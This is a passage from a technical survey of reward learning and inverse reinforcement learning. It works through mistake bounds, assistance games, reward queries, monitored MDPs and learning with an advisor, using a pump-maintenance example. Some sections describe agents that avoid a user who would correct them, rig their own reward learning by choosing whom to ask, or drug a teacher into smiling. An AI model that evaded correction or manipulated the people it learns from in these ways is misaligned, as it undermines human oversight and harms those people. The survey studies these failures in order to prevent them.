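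The agent could estimate the owner's reward by binary search, offering a bonus for each run of the pump and changing it between demonstrations. Running the pump is worthwhile when the reward plus the bonus exceeds 1.52. If the true reward is 1, the agent would offer bonuses of 1.52, 1.02, 0.77 and 0.645. The owner would accept all four, which places the reward between 0.875 and 1. But accepting means running the pump until it breaks, so the four demonstrations would use up four pumps.

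### When the agent cannot choose

In the main setting, the agent has no control over which tasks come up. To cover every possibility, the analysis lets an opponent called nature choose them, even with knowledge of what the agent has done so far. In each task the agent proposes a policy, and its loss is

$$\ell=(\theta_*+R)^{\top}(\eta_*-\eta)$$

where η\* and η are the occupancies of the expert's policy and the agent's. If the loss is at most ε, the expert accepts the proposal and the agent learns nothing more. Otherwise it counts as a mistake, and the expert reveals η\*. The conference version by Amin and colleagues stresses that the agent receives only this yes-or-no verdict and the demonstration, never the size of the loss. Even so, the verdict is a reward query, and the agent makes one in every task.

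The agent keeps a region of candidate rewards in the shape of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions:

1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid around all the rewards between −1 and 1.
2. In each task, take the centre c of the ellipsoid as the estimate and propose the best policy for c + R. (The printed algorithm leaves R out of this step, but the proof needs it.)
3. If the expert accepts, keep the ellipsoid.
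4. If the expert demonstrates η\*, discard every θ for which (θ − c)ᵀ(η\* − η) is negative. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the half that is left.

The proof that this procedure makes a limited number of mistakes has three parts. First, the true reward is never discarded. A mistake means that (θ\* + R)ᵀ(η\* − η) > ε. The agent's policy was the best one for c + R, so (c + R)ᵀ(η\* − η) ≤ 0. Subtracting the two gives

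$$(\theta_*-c)^{\top}(\eta_*-\eta)>\epsilon$$

which puts θ\* in the half that the agent keeps.

Every mistake shrinks the ellipsoid. Because each cut passes through the centre, the new ellipsoid has at most e^{−1/(2(d+1))} times the volume of the old one, by a standard result from linear programming. With d = 10, each mistake removes at least 4.4 per cent of the volume.

Finally, the volume cannot fall below a fixed positive bound. A discarded θ has (θ − c)ᵀ(η\* − η) < 0, so (θ\* − θ)ᵀ(η\* − η) > ε. The absolute differences between two occupancies add up to at most 2, so θ must differ from θ\* by more than ε/2 in at least one entry. Every θ in the original region that is within ε/2 of θ\* in all entries therefore survives every cut, and the surviving region contains a ball of radius ε/4 even if θ\* lies in a corner of the original region.

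The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible volume is (4√d/ε)ᵈ. If M is the number of mistakes, then

$$\frac{M}{2(d+1)}\le d\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon},\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes, regardless of the number of tasks. Halving ε adds about 150 mistakes, but the dimension d has a much larger effect. If each of the 300,000 road segments in the Pittsburgh taxi study had its own reward, d would be 300,000 and the bound would be about 1.8 trillion. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features, which keeps the bound manageable.

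### How many mistakes are unavoidable

Amin and colleagues also show that any algorithm must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In their construction, nature tests one private reward at a time and sets R so that the two available choices look equally good given what the agent knows. The agent is wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves the range for that one reward. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this means at least five mistakes on average. Part of the wide gap between 5 and 1,065 comes from loose bounds.

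Research on recommendation systems has since improved on the upper bound when d is large. In *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) consider a navigation service that suggests a route and then sees which route the driver takes. They bound the total loss instead of the number of mistakes. A learner that loses just under ε in every task never makes a counted mistake, but its total loss grows without limit. Their learner sees the best choice in every round, and its total loss over T rounds is at most on the order of d log T. Another of their algorithms has a bound that does not grow with T but grows faster than exponentially with d.

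Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, give an algorithm whose total loss stays below 13√d for any number of rounds, when the weights and the options are vectors of length at most 1. No algorithm can improve on the order of √d. Theirs can also run on only the tasks in which the expert steps in. Used this way in Amin and colleagues' setting, it makes at most 12.75d/ε mistakes, after adjusting for the different scale of the rewards. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,275 mistakes, slightly worse than the ellipsoid bound. For d = 100 and the same ε, it is 12,750, while the ellipsoid bound is about 121,000.

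These results assume that the expert chooses well. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) and *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) give bounds for people whose choices are sometimes suboptimal.

### Demonstrations by a person

A person can demonstrate a single run more easily than an occupancy, which averages over all possible runs. Amin and colleagues therefore give a second version in which the agent acts and the expert watches. A single run may go well or badly by luck, so the expert judges each action instead of the total reward. An action counts as an error if its long-run value is more than ε below the best available action's.

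The expert then demonstrates from the state where the agent went wrong, because a run from the usual starting state might never get there. One run is too noisy for a reliable cut, so the agent averages over a batch of mistakes before each one. The number of mistakes now grows roughly as d²/ε² instead of d² log(1/ε). With ten states, ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the argument in their proof calls for about 300,000 mistakes per batch and 400 million in all. (The formula in the theorem gives a batch of only 34, which seems to be a slip, as the inequality they use does not support it.)

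Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, extend the ellipsoid method to tasks that depend on a context, such as a patient's age and weight, and allow for experts whose judgement varies slightly. With d context variables and k features, there are dk unknown numbers, and the bound on mistakes grows as d²k² log(dk/((1 − γ)ε)). They warn that experts may be unable to evaluate the agent's policy in practice, and that it is unrealistic to expect exact feature totals from an expert. With sampled runs, the ellipsoid method needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, as do the simpler methods they compare it with, and it does not extend to neural networks.

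### The same owner and the same pump

The unlimited sequence of tasks seems to suit a pump that runs for decades. Nature chooses each task's starting state, so the theorem covers the case where each task starts where the last one stopped. Someone could therefore divide one pump's life into daily tasks, and the bound of 1,065 would still hold.

However, it would reveal little about the pump, because Amin and colleagues' loss compares policies from the start of the current task. The loss is measured per unit of discounted time, so always servicing the pump is worth 0.8 instead of 8. If the agent always runs the pump, its loss is 0.27, which the owner counts as a mistake. Once the pump is broken, the loss is zero in every later task. This is Kosoy's objection to scoring each episode afresh.

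The agent can also break the pump without making any mistakes. Suppose that in every task it proposes to run the pump once and service it from then on. This policy is worth 0.748, which is 0.052 less than always servicing, so with ε = 0.1 the owner accepts it. If each task came with a new pump, the agent would break one in ten, and the owner has agreed to tolerate a loss of that size. With a single pump, the chance that it still works after 22 tasks is about 10 per cent. With a smaller ε, the owner would reject this policy, but the agent would make more mistakes in the worst case.

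The harm a mistake does depends on when the owner notices it. In the version with occupancies, the owner examines the proposed policy and can reject it before the agent acts, so a mistake requires at most a demonstration. In the version with runs, the agent acts before the owner can notice the mistake. If each of 1,065 mistakes meant running the only pump once, the chance of the pump surviving them all would be less than one in 10⁴⁸. Even five mistakes would have a 41 per cent chance of breaking it. After a breakdown, the owner could not give the demonstration, because it has to start from a working pump.

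Checking every policy in advance avoids the damage, but it is demanding, because the owner has to recognise a bad policy from its expected consequences before anything has gone wrong. Amin and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that the owner only has to answer yes or no, and that a flaw the owner fails to notice arguably should not count as a mistake. The second argument works for matters of taste, but not for flaws that cause physical damage, such as a broken pump, whether or not the owner notices them.

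The owner also has no clear point at which to stop checking. Amin and colleagues show that once no possible task could lead the agent into another mistake, its estimate is within ε of θ\* and the owner can stop. But an agent that doesn't choose the tasks cannot ensure that it reaches this point, and a long run of accepted proposals may only mean that the tasks were similar. The theorem limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen, so the owner has to keep checking every proposal with the same care.

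## Learning the reward while acting on it, from 2016

An owner who checks every proposal is teaching the agent while it works. In most earlier methods, the expert demonstrates, the learner infers a reward, and only then does the learner act. A continuing task has no natural point at which to switch from learning to acting. The pump needs attention on the day the agent takes over, and the owner's reactions arrive while the pump runs. The agent has to decide how much work to give up for better information about the reward. It can also influence what information it gets, and under some definitions of its goal it does better by avoiding learning the true reward.

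A note published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, gives the example of a robot that has to deliver an item. The robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user wants it at home and a 40 per cent chance that the user wants it at the office. Delivering it to the right place earns a reward of 1, and delivering it to the wrong place earns 0. The robot finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far and takes the action that maximises it. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user would say so if they saw the robot going the wrong way.

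Under the most likely reward function, which favours home, an undisturbed trip home is worth 1, but the route past the restaurant is worth only 0.6 because the user has a 40 per cent chance of redirecting the robot to the office. A robot that predicts this will take a detour to avoid the user, even if the detour reduces its reward by up to 0.4.

The note offers two remedies. The robot could learn what the user thinks of its conduct as well as its deliveries, since the user would object to being avoided. Or it could treat the right destination as an unknown fact and judge its plans by everything it will have observed by the end. Under the second remedy, the restaurant route is worth 1, because the item always reaches the right place, and the detour is worth 0.6. The robot would now give up as much as 0.4 in reward to meet the user.

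### A game with one hidden reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the second remedy into a game between a human and a robot. Chance first draws a starting state and a reward parameter θ from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. They share one objective:

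$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

The robot's policy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so it can learn about θ only by watching the human. The general game has no learning phase and no end. The robot should satisfy the human's desires rather than adopt them as its own, so if it learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should bring the owner coffee.

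Finding the best pair of policies for two players with different information is normally extremely hard, but here the only difference is that the human knows θ and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who doesn't know θ either. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. This turns the game into a single-agent problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden and the agent keeps a probability for each possibility. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. Because the game reduces to a POMDP of this kind, the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its current beliefs about θ.

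If the human has two actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator still has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the human has full information. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

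Researchers now call such games assistance games. *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), notes that earlier work had explored them only in simple settings, because larger ones require solving intractable decision problems under uncertainty and modeling people accurately. Its assistant helps people build structures in the video game Minecraft. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for repeated assistance games. The paper compares the pair's total reward with what the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned.

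### Two staples or one of each

An expert who knows that a robot is learning from them has a reason to depart from expert behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

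Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer only that θ is below 0.5, estimate θ as the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the first step earns 1, which is 0.02 less. But the robot now infers that the human is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

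The human should switch from making only staples to making one of each when the total from staples alone, 92(1 − θ), falls below the 51 from mixing, which happens at θ = 41/92. By symmetry, the human should make only paperclips above θ = 51/92. Averaged over all values of θ, this policy earns about 69.3, compared with 69 for the expert's, so in this example teaching makes a large difference to a few people and almost none to the rest.

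Their experiment uses a grid in which the reward depends on 3 or 10 features. For the first half of the run, the human steers and the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random position and acts on a reward inferred by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The simulated human either maximised its own reward or chose a path τ by the rule

$$\max_{\tau}\;\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

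where φ(τ) holds the feature totals of the path, φ_θ the totals that the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η the importance of teaching. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little else. The teaching path visited both good areas. Over 500 random rewards, teaching led to lower regret and to better estimates of the reward. It worked best when the robot expected the human to be somewhat noisy, since a robot that expects perfection sees many different rewards as leading to the same path.

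The experiment had no human participants, and the simulated teacher had an accurate model of how the robot would interpret its path. The experiment also brought back a separate learning phase, with a reset between the two halves. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* drops this turn-taking and addresses cooperation in which the two players may have to do entirely different things.

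Teaching is also harder when a lesson can do damage. The pump's owner could show that running has some value by running the pump once, but one such lesson in ten would break it. The owner also may not know the reward at the start. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the human is still learning which options are good while the robot helps. A robot that treats these early choices as settled preferences can do worse than no robot. In a task that runs for years, the record of the human's behavior includes choices made during this period of learning.

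### Working before the answer arrives

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, argue that a single policy should handle both learning and acting. One of their examples is a robot baking a pie for someone who is out and cannot say which filling they want. If the robot must finish learning before it acts, it has to wait or guess, but if it plans for both, it can make the crust, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling later. It can also ask only about choices that come up.

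The pump example shows why an agent should act differently now if it may learn the reward later. Suppose the agent knows the dynamics and the reward of 0.8 for servicing, but the reward for running is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If it is 2, always running is worth 2/0.19 = 10.53. If it is 1, always servicing is worth 8. For an agent that will never find out, always servicing is worth 8 and running once and then servicing is worth 7.98, so the two are almost equal.

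If the owner will return tomorrow and say which it is, a working pump will then be worth the average of 8 and 10.53, or 9.26. Servicing today is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 9.26 = 9.14. Running today is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 9.26 = 9.00, because the pump may break and make the answer useless. The gap grows from 0.02 to 0.13. Expecting to learn more gives an agent a stronger reason to preserve its options, which it would miss if it treated its current estimate as final.

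### Choosing which parent to ask

The robot in the cooperative game can plan for what it will learn but has no incentive to distort it, because θ is fixed before either player acts. Whether real systems would have this property is disputed. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) argued that the models of humans in this research are so loosely specified that a capable agent could push a person into confirming whichever reward is easiest to maximise. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later formalised this concern.

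They define a learning process as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the agent's history h, its full sequence of actions and observations, is complete. A process is unriggable if the agent cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with. In symbols,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy π, and the same holds from any point partway through. The average of two reward functions is itself a reward function, so the sum makes sense. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on which environment μ the agent is in, so that the agent learns about the reward only by learning about the world:

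$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Their example is a child who cannot decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who will adopt the career recommended by the first parent they ask. Being a banker is easier, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. Suppose the child knows that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose the reward function by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

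Now suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever career is right. By the banker's reward, asking the father gives 10 and asking the mother gives 9. By the doctor's reward, asking the father gives 1 and asking the mother gives 0. But the child compares the 9 from asking the mother and then counting as a banker with the 1 from asking the father and then counting as a doctor. It therefore asks the mother, even though this gives 1 less than asking the father under every reward function it is considering.

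If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, because their shared answer is a fact about the world. In an intermediate case, each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The process is then unriggable, because the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, but it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the right career depends on which one the child asks.

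Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. This is because the reward in an uninfluenceable process depends only on the environment, and the agent's beliefs about the environment after a future observation must average out to its current beliefs, whatever it does. A weaker form of the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. For any unriggable process, there is then an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour.

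The matching process can produce reward functions that work mathematically but that nobody would use to describe a parent's wishes. In the example of the parents who toss coins, the world in which both say "banker" must have the reward function 1½R_B − ½R_D, where R_B and R_D are the banker's and doctor's rewards. Worlds in which they disagree have an equal mixture of R_B and R_D. A child who hears "banker" from the mother gives each kind of world a probability of one half, so the average is exactly R_B.

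An unriggable learning process therefore gives limited protection. For example, suppose an agent will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and can reverse its goal beforehand so that it wants its opponent to win. Whether or not it does this, the chance that it will want white to win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses its goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

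Armstrong and colleagues compared two agents on a small grid with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The first agent's reward is an equal mixture of the rewards for the two careers until it asks a parent. The second, "counterfactual" agent's reward is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The mother's answer also serves as the true reward.

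| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | True reward | True reward, counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
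| They agree, on either career | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The agent in the second row knows what either parent would say, but its reward changes only when it hears the answer, so it avoids asking. The agent in the first row wastes four moves on a question whose answer it already knows.

The counterfactual construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but it requires a definition of what the mother would have said and a model good enough to infer it with. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for continuing tasks, because the pump's owner will surely want to revise some instructions over thirty years, and every possible revision gives the agent something to encourage or prevent.

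### Does the problem arise in practice?

In the comments on Armstrong's 2016 post, the researcher Paul Christiano objected that he could not construct a Bayesian agent that would behave like this. Such an agent has one model, in which fixed preferences cause behaviour. If the model implies that the agent's actions affect what people say, the agent discounts what they say accordingly. Otherwise, it sees no benefit in manipulating them.

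Another commenter, jessicata, gave a numerical example. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a person likes heroin, which is worth 5 to them if they do and −5 if they don't, and that they report their taste correctly 80 per cent of the time whether or not they are given it. Giving them heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and doesn't make their report more informative, so the agent leaves them alone.

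Armstrong replied that an agent might predict behaviour with one model and interpret it with another. If the agent assumes that every human choice is rational, and a person asks for more heroin after a forced dose, it will conclude that the person likes heroin when forced to take it. Christiano thought this was an odd design that nobody had proposed, but he agreed that a good model linking behaviour to preferences would be very hard to build. Rohin Shah built a similar example in a comment on Armstrong's later post *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, and found it strange for the same reason: the agent already knows how its action will change its mind.

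The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The cooperative game is uninfluenceable by construction, and in Armstrong and colleagues' analysis that removes the incentive to steer the learning. It remains unclear how closely a working system would follow the game. A system that adopts the user's latest statement as its goal doesn't follow it, and neither does the delivery robot that maximises its current best guess. Both are much easier to build than a reliable model of how preferences produce behaviour.

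An uninfluenceable process can still have a bad reward. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's summary of the 2020 paper, gives the example of an agent whose reward is always the amount that its teacher smiles. The agent cannot change this reward function, so the process passes both tests, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. The definitions protect the process of learning the reward but not the person who provides the evidence.

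### What a reward query is worth

Even a person who answers honestly has to spend time answering. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, lets the agent choose at every step whether to see the reward it has just earned. The agent receives the reward either way, but incurs a penalty c each time it chooses to see it. It aims to maximise total reward minus total penalties.

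Suppose the agent can service the pump in two ways, neither of which can damage it. The usual method earns 0.8. A new method earns either 0.9 or 0.6, with equal probability, so it is worth 0.75 on average and the agent would not use it without further information. To find out, the agent has to use it once, which loses 0.05 on average, and pay for a query. It then keeps the better method and earns 0.85 a step on average, 0.05 more than before. With n steps in all, the query is worth its price if

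$$c<0.05\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})-0.05$$

The highest price worth paying is then:

| Discount factor | One episode of 20 steps | Task without an end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 4.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.89 | 49.90 |

If asking a question subtracts 2 from the agent's reward, the agent should not ask in a single short episode, whatever the discount factor γ. In the endless task, it should ask if γ is 0.99 or more. If γ is 0.9, it should not ask, even though it will then use the second-best method forever. The length of the task matters only to the extent that the discount factor gives weight to later rewards.

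Episodes don't make information less valuable if there are many of them, because a reset restores the pump but does not erase what the agent has learned. One of Krueger and colleagues' rules sets the number of queries for each state and action as

$$N=\frac{k\,E\cdot\mathrm{VOI}}{c}$$

where E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the gain per episode from knowing the reward, and k sets how eager the agent is to ask. If k = 1, the gain is 1 per episode and a query costs 10, the rule gives a tenth of a query for a single episode and about 410 queries for 4,096 episodes, the number in their experiments.

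For choices between fixed options with a known end date, they point out that the agent should do all its asking first and then stop for good. Putting off a question leaves the agent with the same information and less time to use it. In an endless task with a constant discount factor, the time left never shrinks, but the conclusion is similar. An agent that declines to ask today faces the same choice tomorrow, so a question that isn't worth asking today never will be. This holds only if the owner's reward stays the same, because an agent that has stopped asking would not notice a later change.

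Deciding when to stop querying is difficult. One more answer rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that values each query separately tends to stop too soon. When each query carries a penalty, the worst-case loss over n steps grows as n^{2/3}, compared with n^{1/2} when the agent can see rewards without one. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The loss grows faster because telling two nearly equal options apart takes many queries, and each query adds the full penalty to the loss instead of the small difference between the options.

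A state's reward is never worth querying if every policy passes through that state, because the reward cannot affect the choice of policy. A pump that is already broken is an example. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the opposite case, an environment that forks at the first step, where every later reward affects which branch to take and the agent should query all of them. The paper treats the whole problem as planning over the agent's possible future beliefs.

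### When the supervisor leaves the room

A model with a fixed penalty per query assumes that someone is always available to answer. In 2024, Parisi and colleagues introduced monitored MDPs, which use a separate process to model when the agent can see rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that interacts with two systems at once, an environment and a monitor, each with its own states, actions and rewards. At every step, the monitor shows the agent either a number or a blank. If a human supervisor goes home, the agent sees only blanks, but the task and the rewards the supervisor would have given stay the same.

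The monitor's state can depend on what happens in the environment. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent has to walk to a button and press it to switch monitoring on, and it receives a penalty for as long as monitoring stays on. Many exploration methods fail here because they assume that an untried action is good until experience shows otherwise. Pressing the button only lowers the agent's reward, so it never looks good in itself, while an action whose reward stays hidden looks just as promising no matter how often the agent tries it. The agent has to take an action already known to be inferior so that it can then observe rewards.

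*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless if no sequence of actions ever reveals the rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes this situation and uses an expert's behaviour in place of the missing rewards. In intermediate cases, some rewards are visible and others never are. An agent can learn a model of the reward from the visible ones and apply it elsewhere, but this relies on the hidden rewards following the same pattern.

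In a continuing task, the monitor may also become trapped in a state where it no longer reveals rewards. For example, if the only person who can judge the work retires, the agent may keep the pump in good condition for decades without learning anything more about the reward, because it can no longer ask the questions it put off.

### Asking about things that have not happened

Krueger and colleagues' agent can ask only about the action it has just taken, which is a serious limit if the action is dangerous. The agent in the earlier example, which doesn't know whether running the pump earns 1 or 2, can expect 8 if it services without asking. If it runs the pump once and queries the reward, it can expect 9.00 before the query cost is subtracted, so the query is worth up to 1.00. If it could ask about running the pump without doing it, it could expect 9.26 before that cost, and the answer would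 be worth up to 1.26. The difference is the reward the agent can expect to lose by having to run the pump to find out whether it should. Krueger and colleagues left hypothetical questions to future work.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues took them up in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020). Their method, ReQueST, starts with a world model, a neural network that predicts what follows each action. They train it on existing recordings of behaviour, which need not come from an expert. The learner then repeats three steps:

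1. Use the world model to invent a short sequence of behaviour.
2. Ask the user to score what happens in it.
3. Retrain a set of networks that predict the user's scores.

The learner generates four kinds of sequence: some it predicts the user will like, some it predicts the user will dislike, some for which its networks' predictions differ, and some unlike any it has asked about. The first kind exposes mistakes that the agent would exploit, such as a high predicted reward for something useless. The second lets the user describe disasters without anyone having to cause them. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training. Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game. The rewards it learned carried over to new starting conditions better than those learned by earlier methods.

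Simulated users give consistent answers, and both tasks are fairly easy to predict. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz et al., 2022) tested the method with real people on a task in which the agent moves through a three-dimensional world and collects objects. Human contractors supplied all the data, including recordings of safe behaviour for training the world model and scores for the imagined behaviour. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. That is a large improvement, but it may still mean too many accidents when the agent runs a single pump with no replacement.

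The method also shifts the difficulty to learning an accurate world model. Suppose the only recordings come from an owner who always serviced the pump. They contain no example of running, so the model has to extrapolate what running does. If it predicts a 1 per cent chance of a breakdown instead of the true 10 per cent, the owner will watch imagined sequences in which the pump runs for months without breaking down. The owner scores them correctly, with 1 for running and 0 for a broken pump. The learner now has the right reward, but it calculates that always running is worth 9.2, and on the real pump it gets 5.3 instead of the 8 from servicing. Asking the owner to score more sequences would not correct this, because they would all come from the same inaccurate model.

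## One life with irreversible mistakes, from 2017

If the owner has never run the pump, no recording shows what running it does, and a learner with only one pump cannot safely find out. Inverse reinforcement learning is least suited to this setting, where nobody resets the task, the learner knows neither the dynamics nor the reward, and some actions lead into traps. Amin and colleagues' bound on mistakes and Krueger and colleagues' rules for reward queries that carry a penalty give little protection here, because neither prevents one early mistake from ruining everything that follows. Kosoy, and later two other groups, proved guarantees for learners that can turn to a person before they act. Their results differ mainly in what that person has to know.

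### The same action in two worlds

Kosoy's two environments are identical except that the safe and fatal actions are swapped, so a learner without help must fail in one of them. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem because an untried action may lead to either.

A pump owner also has a safe option, servicing, but this does not remove the problem. Suppose that in one world running the pump is harmless and earns 1 a day forever, while in the other the first run always breaks it. A learner that never runs the pump loses 0.2 a day in the harmless world. A learner that runs it immediately loses about 0.8 a day in the fatal one. Let q be the discounted share of the future that still lies ahead when the learner first runs the pump, averaged over any coin tosses it makes. Running at once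 gives q = 1, never running gives q = 0, and waiting gives something in between. With γ close to 1, the losses per day are

$$0.2\,(1-q)\ \text{ in the harmless world},\qquad 0.8\,q\ \text{ in the fatal world}$$

The two worlds look the same until the first run, so q is the same in both. The learner's best choice is q = 0.2, with which it loses 0.16 a day in either world. More time or computing power would not reduce this loss. Reward queries would not reduce it either, because the first informative reward arrives together with the damage.

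Plaut and colleagues group the ways around this problem by their assumptions. Most theory assumes that the learner can recover from every error, through resets or otherwise. A smaller body of work assumes that the learner starts with either the exact rule for what is unsafe or a policy that is certain to be safe. Methods that start with a safe policy still reset the learner periodically. The remaining option is outside help. Kosoy argues that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can do, but that much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. The learner may get it more easily by asking.

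### Delegating to an advisor

In her 2017 essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy lets the agent delegate any choice of action to an advisor who knows both the environment and the reward. The agent sees the advisor's choices but never a reward, so those choices are its only evidence about what is good.

The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each describing an environment, a reward function and how the advisor would behave there. The agent discounts future rewards over a planning scale of t steps, so a reward t steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Kosoy also rescales values to lie between 0 and 1, so always servicing the pump is worth 0.8.

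The advisor may make mistakes, but costly ones have to be rare. If L(a) is the long-run value lost by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards, the advisor must satisfy

$$\frac{\Pr(a)}{\Pr(\text{most likely action})}\;\le\; e^{-\beta L(a)}$$

where β measures how rational the advisor is. Take t = 1,000 days and β = 100. Leaving the pump idle for a day wastes 0.8 of one day's reward, so L is 0.0008, and the owner may do this 92 per cent as often as servicing it. Running the pump has a one-in-ten chance of destroying it, so L is about 0.08, and the owner may do this only about 0.03 per cent as often. An advisor who wastes nearly half the days can therefore still qualify.

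Kosoy's theorem requires the truth to be on the agent's list, which may be infinite as long as someone could number its entries. It also requires β to grow faster than t^{2/3} as the planning scale grows. There is then an agent whose shortfall from optimal behaviour, on the scale from 0 to 1, goes to zero. The environment does not have to be an MDP, since what happens next may depend on the whole history. For a list of N hypotheses, the agent in her proof works as follows:

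1. Give every hypothesis the same probability, update these probabilities after each observation, and discard any hypothesis that falls below t^{−1/3}.
2. Work out the expected loss of each action under the hypotheses that remain.
3. If the best action has an expected loss below 1/(βt^{1/3}), take it. Otherwise delegate.

This agent does not have to identify the reward. Two explanations fit the owner's years of servicing the pump: running it is harmless but earns only 0.5, or running it earns 1 but breaks it one time in ten. Servicing is optimal under both, so an agent with only these two hypotheses services the pump forever, never delegates and never learns which is true.

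The agent has more to learn if it adds a third hypothesis, in which running the pump is harmless and earns 1. Servicing is a mistake under this hypothesis and running is a serious mistake under the second, so the agent delegates to the owner. The owner will almost never run the pump if doing so is dangerous. If it is harmless, a wrong choice loses only a fraction of a day's reward, so an owner who barely meets the condition will choose almost at random. Seeing the owner run the pump once therefore almost rules out the dangerous case. Twenty straight days of servicing would be about a million times more likely if running were dangerous than if it were harmless.

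### Why about t^{2/3} delegations

The two harmless cases are much harder to tell apart, because an almost random owner behaves nearly the same way in both. The agent delegates only when every action has an expected loss of at least 1/(βt^{1/3}). A loss of that size changes the advisor's odds by a factor of e^{t^{−1/3}}, a relative change of roughly t^{−1/3}. The number of observations needed to detect a small effect grows as the inverse square of the effect's size, so here it grows as t^{2/3}. With t = 1,000,000, the effect is about 1 per cent, and the agent needs roughly 10,000 delegations to detect it.

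Kosoy's proof expresses this in terms of information. Each delegation reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least a fixed multiple of t^{−2/3}, and the uncertainty starts at ln N. With |A| actions, the expected number of delegations is at most about

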